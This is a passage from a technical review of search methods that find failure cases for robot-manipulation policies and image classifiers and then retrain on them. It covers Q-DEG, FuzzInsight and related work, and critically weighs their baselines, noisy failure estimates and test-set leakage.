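The team compared Q-DEG with ordinary CMA-ES, which maximizes only the failure rate, and with random scenes close to the default ones. Each method had 3,200 episodes, enough for 800 scenes. At 20 seconds per episode, a search takes about 18 hours. The team then fine-tuned each policy on the shortest successful episode from every scene in which the robot had both failed and succeeded, mixed with some of the policy's original training data.

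The table gives each policy's success rate on the default tasks and its average success rate over three sets of held-out scenes, one set from each search method.

| Policy | Before fine-tuning | Random scenes | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8%; 37% | 68.6%; 43% | 82.6%; 33% | 89.6%; 45% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2%; 50% | 94.8%; 62% | 86.7%; 58% | 93.8%; 74% |
| π0.5 | 98.4%; 57% | 85.6%; 63% | 93.6%; 74% | 95.6%; 76% |

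Q-DEG had the highest average on the harder scenes for all three policies. Ordinary CMA-ES did much worse on two of the policies and left π0-FAST less robust than before. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its scenes clustering around a few configurations. A search that finds very harmful scenes can therefore produce poor training data if those scenes are too similar.

The advantage over random scenes is less certain than it appears in the table, because the random scenes stayed close to the defaults while the other two methods could move far from them. The team also tested scenes drawn uniformly from the whole allowed range. For π0-FAST, this yielded no usable scenes, because none produced both successes and failures. For π0.5, it yielded about 179, and fine-tuning on them gave a 70% average on the harder scenes and 94.0% on the default tasks. Uniform draws thus closed about half of the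 13-point gap between random scenes and Q-DEG. Random scenes at an intermediate distance from the defaults might do even better, especially for the weaker policies.

Four episodes also give a noisy estimate of a scene's failure rate. If a robot fails in 10% of episodes on an easy scene, it has a 34% chance of failing at least once in four, which would make the scene look harmful. The results for π0.5 show signs of this noise. Every held-out random scene for this policy had caused at least one failure in four episodes during the search, so its success rate on them was at most 75%. When the team retested the policy on these scenes, it succeeded 77.4% of the time.

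The team tested each policy on a real robot arm, with 20 trials on each of two bowl-grasping tasks. They report that the policy fine-tuned with Q-DEG reached the right bowl more consistently, while the others often moved to the same wrong places. The result is encouraging but covers only two tasks and one kind of robot arm.

### Retraining on images found by fuzzing

A program can also divide a fixed number of queries among many images without giving them all the same setting. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) does this with fuzzing, a software-testing method that repeatedly alters inputs and keeps the promising ones. The program starts with correctly classified images and applies changes such as fog, rain, blur and altered brightness. It keeps an altered image for further changes if the image makes the network behave in a new way, as measured by a "coverage" score. It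 stores misclassified images as failures.

Each search ran for 15,000 iterations. The team then retrained the networks only on the failures found with one coverage score and tested them on failures found with others. Average accuracy on those failures rose from 2.8% to 80.4% across four datasets. The starting figure is close to zero because the program stores only images that the original network got wrong.

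The test is also easier than it looks because all the searches started from the same test images, so a retrained network has probably seen other altered versions of many of the images it was tested on. The same problem affects accuracy on the original test images, which fell by only 0.37 points on average and rose by more than three points on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Vekariya and colleagues take the rise as a sign of better generalisation, but the network had just trained on altered copies of those images. A fair test would start the fuzzing from training images and keep the test images separate.

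Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) warn in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* that a retrained network may have memorised the failures used to retrain it, so rerunning those tests is a less reliable check than it is for repaired software. They recommend testing the network on a separate set of altered images, preferably made by a different method.

FuzzInsight found that the choice of coverage score made little difference to robustness but a large difference to running time. The fastest score took about two hours per search on average, and the slowest took more than two days. The rule for choosing which image to alter next mattered more. With an older rule from TensorFuzz, the search found failures from only 7% of the starting images, and retraining on them cut accuracy on the original test images by 21 points on average. With a rule that limits how often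 the program can return to the same image, the search found failures from 78% of the starting images, and retraining on those had almost no effect on accuracy on the original test images.

Spreading the search over more images probably gives better training data, as in Q-DEG. But here it also means the network trains on altered copies of more of the test images, so the size of the benefit is unclear. FuzzInsight does not compare its method with retraining on random fog, rain and blur, so it does not show whether the search was needed.

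Wang and colleagues found that guidance can also matter little when choosing which failures to retrain on. Selecting them at random from a pool improved robustness about as much as using an established loss-based rule. Their own rule did better by 12% to 18%. It gives priority to failures whose close neighbours get the same wrong label, and therefore to broad regions of failure over isolated points. These tests used gradient-based changes to pixels, so the result may not apply to weather.

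### When the model changes after the search

Stored failures can go out of date as the network changes, and further training on foggy images won't reveal a new weakness in low sun. This may be one reason SENSEI did much better than a single round of retraining.

Volpi and Murino's program searches again every five epochs, which on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images means about 1,950 weight updates between searches. VIAT updates only some of its distributions in each epoch, so others may be several epochs old. Wide distributions partly compensate for this because they are more likely to include views that are still harmful. Q-DEG and FuzzInsight search only once, before retraining, so they don't look for new failures in the retrained model.

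Q-DEG's held-out scenes have the same limitation, since the team found them by searching against the original policy. A policy could improve on all of them and still have new weaknesses elsewhere. Volpi and Murino ran new searches against each trained network, which makes their results more convincing on this point. Doing the same for one of the robot policies would take another 3,200 episodes, or about 18 hours at 20 seconds each.
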